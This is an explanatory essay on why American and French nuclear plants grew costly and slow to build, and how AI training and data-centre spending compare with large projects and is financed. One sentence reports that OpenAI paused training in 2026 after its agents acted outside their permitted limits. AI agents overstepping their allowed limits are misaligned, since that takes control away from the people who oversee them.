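Most buyers in 1966 and 1967 accepted the risk of cost overruns themselves, although hardly anyone had built a large reactor on those terms. These buyers based their estimates on the turnkey prices. There were warnings, including General Electric's statement in its annual report that earlier commitments made to win customers were still affecting its earnings.

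The buyers had other reasons to be confident. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) attributes the boom partly to rapid growth in electricity demand, which favoured large plants. Most power companies were also regulated monopolies. State commissions set their prices to cover costs and provide a return on investment, so a more expensive plant could mean a higher profit. The companies could also expect to pass overruns on to customers, which vendors could not. Montgomery and Quirk think this is one reason turnkey contracts disappeared. A vendor would have had to add a large safety margin to the price, and the power companies preferred to carry the risk themselves.

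### Rising costs and longer construction

The cost estimates rose while the reactors were under construction. In early 1968, the owners of reactors ordered in 1967 expected them to cost an average of $148 per kilowatt. By April 1976, they expected $539. General inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase.

Nuclear plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, including interest, according to the US Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. Those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100 on the same basis. At that price, a one-gigawatt reactor would cost around $10 billion in 2025 dollars. About three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment per kilowatt. The rest came from interest, longer construction and prices that rose faster than general inflation.

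The early delays came largely from having too many orders at once. A 1970 survey of delayed projects found labour trouble at 28 plants, slow licensing at 25, late delivery of pressure vessels (the steel containers that hold the reactor core) at 21 and public opposition at 16. The AEC was overloaded too. In 1966 it handled uncontested applications in ten months or less, but by 1970 the technical reviews before a hearing alone took a year and a half or more.

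In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine environmental effects much more thoroughly. Regulators also tightened safety standards, sometimes for plants already under construction. The wait for a construction permit grew from about 12 months for companies that applied in 1966 to about 41 months for those that applied in 1970. The time from application to commercial operation rose from seven years to more than nine.

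The typical reactor order grew from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to more than 1,000 a decade later, because engineers expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt. According to the Energy Information Administration, they would have cost less if they had taken no longer to build, but they did take longer, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

### What interest adds to a late plant

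A power station earns nothing until it opens, while lenders and shareholders expect a return on their money from the day the company spends it. One can estimate the effect from the average time between spending the money and selling the first electricity:

cost at opening ≈ construction cost × (1 + interest rate)^(average wait in years)

Suppose a company spends $6 billion building a reactor, spread evenly over the construction period. If construction takes six years, the average wait between spending the money and starting to operate the plant is three years. If it takes twelve years, the average wait is six. If the company finishes in six years but then has to leave the plant idle for another six, perhaps because of a licensing dispute, the average wait is nine.

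| What happens | Cost at opening, 5 percent interest | Cost at opening, 10 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in six years | $6.9 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Built in twelve years | $8.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Built in six years, then idle for six | $9.3 billion | $14.1 billion |

The idle plant is the most expensive because interest builds up on the whole sum throughout the delay. At 10 percent, the six idle years add $6.1 billion, more than the plant cost to build. Delays also tend to come with overruns. If the twelve-year plant costs twice as much to build as planned, its total cost by opening is $21 billion at 10 percent interest, about 2.7 times the $8.0 billion its owner would have expected at the start.

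*Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (Cour des comptes, 2012), a report by French state auditors, applies the same calculation to the country's existing reactors. With an average wait of 3.24 years and an interest rate of 4.5 percent above inflation, interest adds €12.8 billion to a cost of €83.2 billion. EDF's rate of 7.8 percent would raise the interest to €23 billion. The average wait for the two reactors at Chooz was ten years, partly because the design of a new control system failed and partly because EDF put off opening reactors it didn't yet need. At 4.5 percent, ten years of interest adds 55 percent to the cost.

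Only the part of the interest rate above inflation makes a plant more expensive in constant dollars. That real rate was below zero in the United States in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so the high interest rates of the 1970s were less of a burden than they appear. They still left the power companies short of cash. Regulators commonly let a company record the interest on an unfinished plant as income, but the company couldn't collect the money from customers until the plant opened. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, shows that this paper income made up a growing share of the companies' earnings. Real interest rates rose sharply after 1981, which did the most harm to companies that had started building in the mid-1970s and still hadn't finished.

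### Cancellations and the Washington default

American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but after the oil crisis of 1973 growth fell to around 3 percent. A power company planning for 7 percent growth would expect to need almost twice as much electricity after ten years. With 3 percent growth it would need only about a third more, so it could do without nearly two-thirds of the new capacity it had planned. Because a reactor took about ten years to license and build, many companies had ordered reactors they no longer needed.

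Cancelling a reactor cost least before construction began, and about half of the reactors in the pipeline in 1976 were still waiting for a construction permit. Power companies cancelled another eight in 1977. About half of the more than 200 reactors they had ordered never opened, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, a critical account by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. In 1978, Montgomery and Quirk could not yet tell whether the fall in orders was permanent or a lull like the one in 1969.

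The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* notes that most power companies building reactors had their credit ratings cut, some several times, but that bondholders lost money in only a few cases. Shareholders, electricity customers and the government bore most of the losses.

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by publicly owned electricity companies in Washington State, started building five reactors at once. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to almost $24 billion, while the region's demand for electricity fell far short of the forecasts. In January 1982 the agency canceled reactors 4 and 5. It had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for them, which 88 local power companies had promised to repay whether or not the reactors ran. In June 1983 the state's Supreme Court ruled that many of those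 companies had lacked the legal authority to make that promise. The agency defaulted on the bonds that summer, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, backed most of the debt for the other three reactors, and those bondholders were still paid even though only one of the three opened.

### Westinghouse, V.C. Summer and Vogtle

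Half a century after the turnkey plants, Westinghouse again took on much of the risk of overruns, for four reactors of a new design, two at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Construction went badly at both sites, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Its parent company, Toshiba, had guaranteed its obligations and agreed to pay the owners of both projects fixed sums, but these were much smaller than the cost of finishing the work. That July, the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it after spending about $9 billion.

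Vogtle's owners decided to continue. One difference was that they had federal loan guarantees, which eventually covered about $12 billion in loans. With a guarantee, a company can borrow at close to the government's interest rate, because the government repays the loan if the company cannot. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that such a guarantee is worth between 9 and 21 percent of the loan. If that range applies to Vogtle, its guarantees were worth between $1.1 billion and $2.5 billion, a useful subsidy but small compared with an overrun of more than $16 billion.

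Georgia Power's customers also paid part of the cost years before the reactors opened. By December 2020 they had paid $3.5 billion of the interest through their monthly bills, according to Associated Press' *$30B Georgia Power nuclear plant delayed 6 more months*. Customers in South Carolina had also paid in advance, so this alone can't explain why only the Georgia project survived. In 2023 Georgia Power agreed to leave $2.6 billion of its costs to its shareholders instead of its customers.

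### The French programme

Around 1970 France dropped its own reactor design and licensed Westinghouse's, which gave it the same technology as the United States. But all the French orders came from state-owned EDF, which bought 58 reactors in just three sizes. They entered service between 1978 and 2002. Construction cost €83.2 billion in 2010 euros, or €96 billion with interest. The figure without interest is about $120 billion in 2025 dollars, three times the cost of the Manhattan Project and almost two-thirds of Apollo's. The Cour des comptes (2012) puts the total at €188 billion including older reactors, fuel plants, research and the experimental Superphénix reactor.

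In 1996 EDF estimated that it had funded half of the programme from its own income and 42 percent by borrowing, and that the state had provided the remaining 8 percent as capital. The company's total debt rose from €7.7 billion in 1975 to €46 billion in 1990. Lenders assumed that the state would never let EDF fail, so they charged it about the same interest rate as they charged the government. But from 1981 to 1983 the state kept electricity prices low to fight inflation, and EDF lost €2.8 billion.

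EDF also overestimated demand. In 1983 and again in 1986 it delayed opening new reactors by several months, mainly to avoid excess capacity. American companies cancelled reactors, but EDF slowed down and finished its own. It could wait for demand to catch up because its debt was cheap and it had no competitors. As the new reactors began to earn money, EDF reduced the debt and lowered its prices.

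### Did costs have to rise?

Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, argued in 2010 that French reactors had become more expensive as EDF built more of them, which he called "negative learning by doing". He calculated that the last ones cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. But EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so he estimated it from the company's total yearly investment.

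The Cour des comptes published the actual costs two years later, and they show a much smaller rise. In 2010 euros, the 900-megawatt reactors cost an average of €1.05 million per megawatt to build, the 1,300-megawatt reactors €1.24 million and the last four, of 1,450 megawatts, €1.44 million, an increase of 38 percent from the first group to the last. The most expensive pair cost only twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest. The auditors attributed the increase mainly to stricter regulations and the extra cost of the first reactors of each design. A second pair on the same site often cost much less. At Dampierre, for example, it cost a quarter less than the first because the two pairs could share facilities.

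The economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used these figures and came to a more hopeful conclusion than Grubler. They found that costs rose when EDF moved to larger designs but that repeating the same design saved money. Dessus and Laponche (2016), two French critics of nuclear power, say that the programme as a whole never achieved the cost reductions one would expect from industrial experience. Both claims can be true, since EDF changed the design twice and may have lost much of what it had saved by repetition.

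In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus extended the argument to 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much less in France and Japan than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea, which suggests that the American increase was not inevitable. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes their study as a challenge to the usual account of ever-rising costs.

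Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied that the study included early experimental reactors, which make the starting costs misleading, and that it left out interest. Another group of critics, including Benjamin Sovacool, also objected to leaving out the cost of delay, which can be a large part of what a late plant costs, as the example above shows. Lovering and her co-authors answered that leaving out interest makes it possible to compare countries with different interest rates. Critics also doubted the Korean figures, which came from Korea's own industry and which outsiders could not check.

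Lovering's choice is reasonable for comparing engineering costs, and the table of costs above also uses it. It is less suitable for judging whether a reactor was a good investment. The French part of her argument is the best supported because it rests on audited figures, while the Korean part needs better evidence.

EDF now expects to spend €72.8 billion in 2020 euros on six new French reactors of an improved EPR design, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Adjusted for inflation, that is about five times the cost per gigawatt of France's existing reactors.

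### Finance, regulation and demand

High real interest rates can't have started the collapse in American reactor orders, because orders fell from 33 in 1974 to 4 in 1975 and real rates stayed low until after 1981. A shortage of cash may have contributed, since power companies had to pay for many plants at once while fuel prices and interest rates were rising. Later, expensive borrowing made it harder to finish plants that were already behind schedule. Finance also strongly influenced which projects survived and who took the losses.

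Orders for nuclear plants had collapsed four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the end of the boom. The accident did lead regulators to demand expensive changes to unfinished plants.

Historians disagree most about regulation. Montgomery and Quirk blame industrial bottlenecks for most of the cost increases before 1970 and changes in licensing for most of those after. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4* puts more weight on the industry's sudden expansion, which brought a rush of orders for large, specialised equipment that few factories could make. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* adds that builders moved to contracts that reimbursed all their costs, which gave them little reason to work efficiently. Even a small cable change had to go back to an engineer for new drawings and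 a new inspection. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that American policy choices caused the cost increases, because some other countries avoided such increases.

The Energy Information Administration found that plants that took longer to build also used more labour and materials, but it warned that the delay was not necessarily the cause. A new safety rule, a design mistake or a badly managed site can each make a project both slower and more expensive, and the statistics cannot separate their effects. Management clearly mattered to some extent, because companies that ran their own construction sites had lower costs under the same federal rules.

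Weaker demand is the best explanation for the sudden end of new orders. Costs had been rising quickly since the late 1960s, yet power companies ordered more reactors in 1972 than in any previous year, and almost as many in 1973. They stopped only when they no longer expected to need the electricity. France had cheaper borrowing and much smaller cost increases, but it also built more reactors than it could immediately use. EDF's construction spending peaked in the early 1980s, and the company opened no new reactor between 2002 and 2024.

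## When AI spending passes each project, and how long the growth can last

A one-gigawatt cluster, at about $38 billion, costs slightly more than the two new reactors at Vogtle and about three times as much as the James Webb Space Telescope. No final training run with a public cost estimate has cost nearly as much as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The table compares four AI costs with the cost of each project in 2025 dollars. Where the AI cost is lower, the table shows it as a percentage of the project's cost.

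| Project and cost | Final training run, $1 billion | One developer's R&D compute in 2026, $25 billion | One-gigawatt cluster, $38 billion | Industry capex in 2026, $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC with detectors, $10.5 billion | 10% | passed, 2.4× | passed, 3.6× | passed, 95× |
| James Webb without operation, $12 billion | 8% | passed, 2.1× | passed, 3.2× | passed, 83× |
| Superconducting Super Collider as planned, $23.5 billion | 4% | passed, 1.1× | passed, 1.6× | passed, 43× |
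| ITER, at least $28 billion | 4% | 89% | passed, 1.4× | passed, 36× |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, $34 billion | 3% | 74% | passed, 1.1× | passed, 29× |
| Manhattan Project, $40 billion | 3% | 63% | 95% | passed, 25× |
| Hinkley Point C, $65 billion | 2% | 38% | 58% | passed, 15× |
| Apollo, $190 billion | 0.5% | 13% | 20% | passed, 5× |

The $1 billion for a run is the top of the press estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The $25 billion is half of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. OpenAI has not published how much of that is for R&D, but it had expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Its total computing bill that year was $16 billion, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. The $1 trillion is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS.

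Only the cluster column is a like-for-like comparison. Colossus 2, the largest cluster in operation, cost about $47 billion and has probably passed the Manhattan Project too, though its cost could be as low as $34 billion. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should pass Hinkley Point C in 2028. ITER costs $65 billion under US accounting, so it is less clearly behind AI than it appears in the table.

R&D compute is better compared with a project's yearly spending. The LHC and ITER each cost around $1 billion per year of construction, and by 2024 OpenAI was spending more than five times that on R&D compute. If that spending reached $25 billion a year, it would also exceed the Manhattan Project's peak year (about $16 billion after inflation), but not NASA's ($60 billion). Industry capex pays for many sites at once, so its closest counterpart is a national building programme. France's 58 reactors cost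 about $120 billion over several decades, an eighth of what the AI industry is spending in one year.

### When a single run reaches the same prices

If the cost of the largest run starts at C₀ and grows g-fold a year, it reaches a project's cost C* after

t = ln(C* ÷ C₀) ÷ ln g

years. Grok 4 is a convenient starting point, because Epoch AI has published a detailed estimate of its cost, $490 million in July 2025. The LHC cost about 21 times as much. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a run would take ln 21.4 ÷ ln 3.5 = 2.4 years to catch up, which means the end of 2027.

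The last column of the next table starts from Astra instead, at $750 million in September 2026, and assumes costs only double each year.

| Project | From Grok 4, 3.5-fold a year | From Grok 4, 2.4-fold a year | From Astra, 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC with detectors | late 2027 | early 2029 | mid-2030 |
| James Webb | early 2028 | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | mid-2028 | late 2029 | mid-2031 |
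| ITER | late 2028 | early 2030 | late 2031 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | late 2028 | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| Manhattan Project | early 2029 | mid-2030 | mid-2032 |
| Hinkley Point C | mid-2029 | early 2031 | early 2033 |
| Apollo | early 2030 | early 2032 | mid-2034 |

The dates depend much less on the cost estimates than on the growth rate. If Grok 4 actually cost twice as much, every date based on it comes earlier by ln 2 ÷ ln g years, which is under seven months at 3.5-fold growth and nine or ten months at 2.4-fold. Using $65 billion instead of $28 billion for ITER delays its date by only eight to twelve months. The growth rate matters most for the expensive projects, and it shifts Apollo's date by more than four years.

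The dates in the first column are probably too early, because the cost of the most expensive runs has grown only two- to threefold a year since GPT-4. If Astra cost between $500 million and $1 billion and growth stays in that range, a run will pass the LHC's cost between late 2028 and early 2031.

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and again in September. It did so for safety reasons, after its agents had acted outside their permitted limits, not because training had become too expensive.

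OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 is nearly five times the price of an LHC-priced run, but the run would tie up a large share of the company's equipment. At the earlier estimate of $9.3 billion per gigawatt per year, $10.5 billion buys the use of about 4.1 gigawatts for 100 days. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put its capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The run would therefore occupy most of OpenAI's capacity for more than three months, delaying work for its customers and other researchers. A run at Vogtle's price would need about 13 gigawatts, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is only in the "low double-digit" range.

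### How long a run can last

A longer run needs fewer chips at any one time. Spread over 8.6 months, the run that costs as much as the LHC would need 1.6 gigawatts, about a quarter more than Colossus 2 has now. But a developer that starts early is committed to the methods and chips available then, and a rival that starts later with better ones may finish at the same time with a better model.

The simplest model of this trade-off assumes a fixed finishing date. Each year of delay improves what a developer gets from every month of computing but leaves fewer months to compute. If the improvement is exponential, the best compromise is a run of

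length in years = 1 ÷ (ln a + ln h)

where a is the yearly gain from better algorithms and h the yearly gain from cheaper computing. Epoch AI uses 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware, which gives 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 percent range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because nobody knows the speed of algorithmic progress very well.

The result depends almost entirely on algorithmic progress. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates a limit of 42.6 months if only hardware improves. The model also assumes that a run cannot benefit from anything developers learn after it starts, although they can add chips and sometimes change their methods during a run. Epoch AI's own estimates have also changed. Its *The longest training run* put the limit at less than three months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware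 during training, and less than 1.2 years for those who can. GPT-4.5's run took at least 90 days, so the stricter limit no longer seems to constrain developers, if it ever did.

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5's training run took about 122 days in the middle estimate, and growth of 1.4-fold a year from there would also reach the limit in the middle of 2027.

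Once runs stop getting longer, their cost can keep growing at the old rate only if developers add chips faster than before. If they don't, growth of 3.5-fold a year falls to 2.5-fold (3.5 ÷ 1.4), and 2.4-fold falls to 1.7-fold. If the change comes in May 2027, the faster trend, starting from Grok 4, would reach the LHC in early 2028 and Vogtle in mid-2029, each a few months later than in the table. The slower trend would reach the LHC in early 2030 and Vogtle in 2032, almost two years later than in the table. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up for the slowdown by building clusters faster or by spreading runs over several sites.

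### Power, factories and waiting

Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they supply. Berg and Ho imagine a national AI project that needs 7.4 gigawatts, and estimate that enough gas-fired generation to supply it would cost about $8 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the cluster itself would cost around $280 billion. But power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a government could avoid this delay by taking over the 8.8 gigawatts of gas capacity that American companies already plan to install in 2027. A private developer can't do that and has to compete with other buyers for turbines and grid connections.

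A developer could still get a lot of power by spreading a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a training network spread across the United States could draw between 2 and 45 gigawatts by 2030. A run that cost as much as Vogtle would need 5 gigawatts if it lasted 8.6 months, which is near the low end of that range. A run that cost as much as Apollo would need 28 gigawatts for the same period, which is far less plausible for one developer.

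The largest AI sites may already be growing more slowly. The record for power at a single site has risen 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. If it kept rising at that rate from Colossus 2, the largest site would have about 4.3 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site then to be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with just under 2.3 gigawatts, which implies growth of 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so any larger site due by then should already be under construction. Epoch AI could have missed one, and owners can still expand their plans. Otherwise, growth in the size of the largest site will have slowed, though total spending on all sites will not necessarily have done so.

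Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth slows as projects take longer to complete. A small developer can rent chips within days. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre with its power supply takes two to three years, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to increase spending a thousandfold in one step because they can't know the returns, so they increase it perhaps tenfold and look at the results before going further. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait for results. OpenAI's stock of computing was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

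So far this slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's budget, which was due to triple in 2026, though some of that increase covered higher prices rather than more chips. Builders can also shorten the wait, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that each tenfold step may add only about half as much delay as it assumed. The argument also concerns a developer's whole stock of computing, so a final run can keep growing for a while after the stock's growth slows if the developer gives it a larger share. Astra's run took only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's planned computing budget, which leaves plenty of room to increase that share.

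### When the largest developers run out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry that supplies them because most AI chips were being used for other things. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably at least 1 million, together 15 to 20 percent of the total. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it rented many of them to cloud customers and used others for purposes such as recommending videos. Even the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half of the total.

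OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates continued from a combined share of 20 percent, the two companies' share after t years would be

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's AI computing power would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. It would reach that level sooner if the world's supply grew more slowly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has lately grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80 percent in three years.

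After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. With price-performance rising 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold (4 ÷ 1.5 to 4 ÷ 1.3). From Epoch AI's starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach around $3 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, and $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, which is most of the annual output of the United States today. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

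Computing power would keep growing even if spending slowed. If spending stayed flat after a year in which the world's stock of chips had tripled, and price-performance kept rising 1.4-fold a year, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold the next year and 1.7-fold the year after, because each year's purchases would be large compared with everything installed before. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms, but the fourfold growth OpenAI has been used to would end.

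### What the industry spends and what forecasters expect

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publish their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined total at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion for the first nine months. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, up from the total of about $640 billion they forecast in January. Microsoft recently cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

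Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and Amazon also builds warehouses. But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. Forecasters count different things, so their totals are not interchangeable.

UBS tries to count all AI capex. After the third-quarter results, it raised its forecasts to $1 trillion for 2026 and $1.4 trillion for 2027 and added a first estimate of $1.5 trillion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. Ekonomim's *UBS* gives more exact figures for the earlier years. The market research firm TrendForce counts the total capex of nine American and Chinese cloud companies, which it expects to grow 106 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

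| Forecaster, billions of dollars | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | All AI capex | 506 | 998 | 1,447 | 1,500 |
| TrendForce | All capex of nine cloud companies | 465 | 957 | over 1,500 | no forecast |
| Fitzgerald | All capex of four companies | no figure | 720 to 740 | about 1,000 | no forecast |

None of these forecasters is impartial. UBS manages money and sells investment advice, and its forecast came with a recommendation not to abandon AI shares. TrendForce sells its research to the electronics industry, which supplies the equipment. Fitzgerald is an angel investor and consultant who clearly doubts that the spending will pay off but expects it to keep rising.

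UBS's figures imply that spending will grow 97 percent in 2026, 45 percent in 2027 and 4 percent in 2028. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* reports the bank's view that growth could peak in 2027, as the spending strains the companies' cash flow. The 45 percent growth in 2027 is far below the 170 to 210 percent that Epoch AI's argument requires once the spare chips are gone.

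The next table combines the two sets of figures to estimate when that happens. It assumes that price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year and that nobody scraps old chips. It also assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing and that their computing keeps quadrupling.

| End of year | AI capex in the year, UBS | Growth in the world's computing | Share needed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
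|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $506 billion | 3.0-fold | 20% |
| 2026 | $998 billion | 2.8-fold | 28% |
| 2027 | $1,447 billion | 2.3-fold | 49% |
| 2028 | $1,500 billion | 1.8-fold | 107% |

By the end of 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic would need more chips than the world had. If they started with 15 percent of the world's supply, they would need 80 percent by then, which is hardly more realistic because Google and Meta own a large part of the supply and want it for themselves. If UBS is right, fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic has to end by 2028. Threefold growth would take them to only 45 percent by then and could last somewhat longer.

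UBS has forecast this slowdown before, and its spending estimates have always been too low. UBS's *Evidence of monetization in AI points to large return potential* (2025) reports that spending in 2025 was more than 25 percent above the bank's original projection for 2027. *Why UBS thinks the AI rally has much further to run* (2025) reports a forecast of $571 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion by 2030. By June 2026, the bank had raised its 2026 forecast by about 44 percent, to $820 billion, and expected growth of just 21 percent in 2027, according to investingLive's *AI fiscal spending and credit growth to drive markets higher UBS says* (2026). Its estimate for 2028 may also be too low.

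However, more money will not necessarily mean more computing. Ekonomim reports that UBS attributes much of the growth in spending to the price of memory chips. Spending on memory rises from $71 billion in 2025 to $367 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2027, while all other AI spending rises from $435 billion to $631 billion and then falls to about $525 billion. Memory's share of AI capex in 2027, almost two-thirds, is surprisingly high, and the figures come from a short press report. If they are roughly right, the world's computing will grow more slowly than the table above assumes. If higher memory prices cancelled out the improvement in chips entirely, quadrupling the computing would mean quadrupling the spending.

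UBS has named several developments that would lead it to expect a turning point, including slower revenue growth at AI developers, weaker use of cloud capacity, better algorithms that sharply reduced the need for computing, and larger investments that stopped producing better models. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027* also reports the bank's warning that shortages of power, transmission lines and data centres could delay both construction and the income from it.

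### Earlier forecasts of a ceiling

People have predicted for years that the cost of training would soon stop growing. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers found that the computing used for the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated the cost of this trend at Google's cloud rates and compared the results with the costs of large scientific projects.

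On their calculation, one training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory in California, by October 2022, and as much as the search for the Higgs boson, which they put at $13.25 billion, by May 2023. It would pass a year of Apollo in October 2024 and the whole output of the United States in June 2026. (Their figure for Apollo, 2.2 percent of the economy, looks too high, since Berg and Ho put all of NASA at 0.8 percent in its peak year, but at this growth rate the correction makes the date only five months earlier.) Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the run would overtake the American economy by May 2027, only 11 months later. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every chip in every data centre for three years.

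Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already, and they were right. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing that the trend predicted for 2020. In May 2023, when a training run would have cost over $13 billion on that trend, the most expensive known model was GPT-4, at $40 million to $80 million. But growth slowed much less than this gap suggests. Since 2020 the computing for the largest language models has doubled every 5.2 months instead of every 3.4. Over five years, that multiplies it by about 3,000, while the old rate would have multiplied it by about 200,000. Lohn and Musser expected a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop, but their forecast that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computing has held up less well.

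A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a run would cost $233 billion, 1 percent of American output in 2021. Extending the existing trend gave 2032. The study's best guess was 2040, based on the cost growing only about 1.6-fold a year after 2025. Its guess for the largest run of 2025 was $380 million, close to the later estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The slower growth is still possible. Starting from Grok 4, it would bring the cost to about $830 million by September 2026, which is well within the range for Astra, but that range is so wide that it would also fit no growth.

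Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, published by the Brussels research institute Bruegel, feared an "economic winter" for AI if investments did not bring proportional returns. The four largest spenders have since almost tripled their yearly capital spending, from about $250 billion in 2024. Investors have therefore continued, but this doesn't show whether the returns will justify the spending.

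Forecasters who expected faster growth have been no more accurate. In August 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025 (Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). The largest 2025 training run with a public estimate cost a twentieth as much.

Meyer also describes the longest-range warning, from Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing. In a 2023 post called "This can't go on", Heim calculated that by the mid-2030s the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP. It is too early to judge that date. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, a training run would cost as much as today's GDP, about $30 trillion, in 2034, or in 2038 if they grow 2.4-fold a year. Heim expected growth to stop long before that. He told Meyer that a run costing 1 percent of GDP would have to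 produce a very capable model to be worth it. Such a run would now cost about $300 billion, more than one and a half times the cost of Apollo. A developer would face that decision in 2030 at the faster growth rate, or in 2032 at the slower one.

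## How the AI build-out is paid for

Until recently, the large cloud companies paid for their clusters mostly with cash from older businesses, such as Google's advertising. That cash no longer covers the full cost, so they now also sell a lot of bonds. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by selling shares, and lenders pay for chips and buildings that the developers have promised to rent. These sources overlap. For example, Google invests in Anthropic, which pays Google for computing, so adding up the amounts below would count some dollars twice.

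### Cash from existing businesses

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that combined capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle had been growing about 70 percent a year, while their combined operating cash flow had been growing about 23 percent. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The share of cash flow spent on capex was growing 1.38-fold a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23), so a company that spent half its cash flow on capex would be spending all of it a little over two years later.

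The crossing date is approximate. Epoch AI fitted the trends to quarterly results from spring 2023 to early 2026, and starting the cash-flow trend earlier can move the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year, and correcting for such seasonal patterns delays the crossing by about a quarter.

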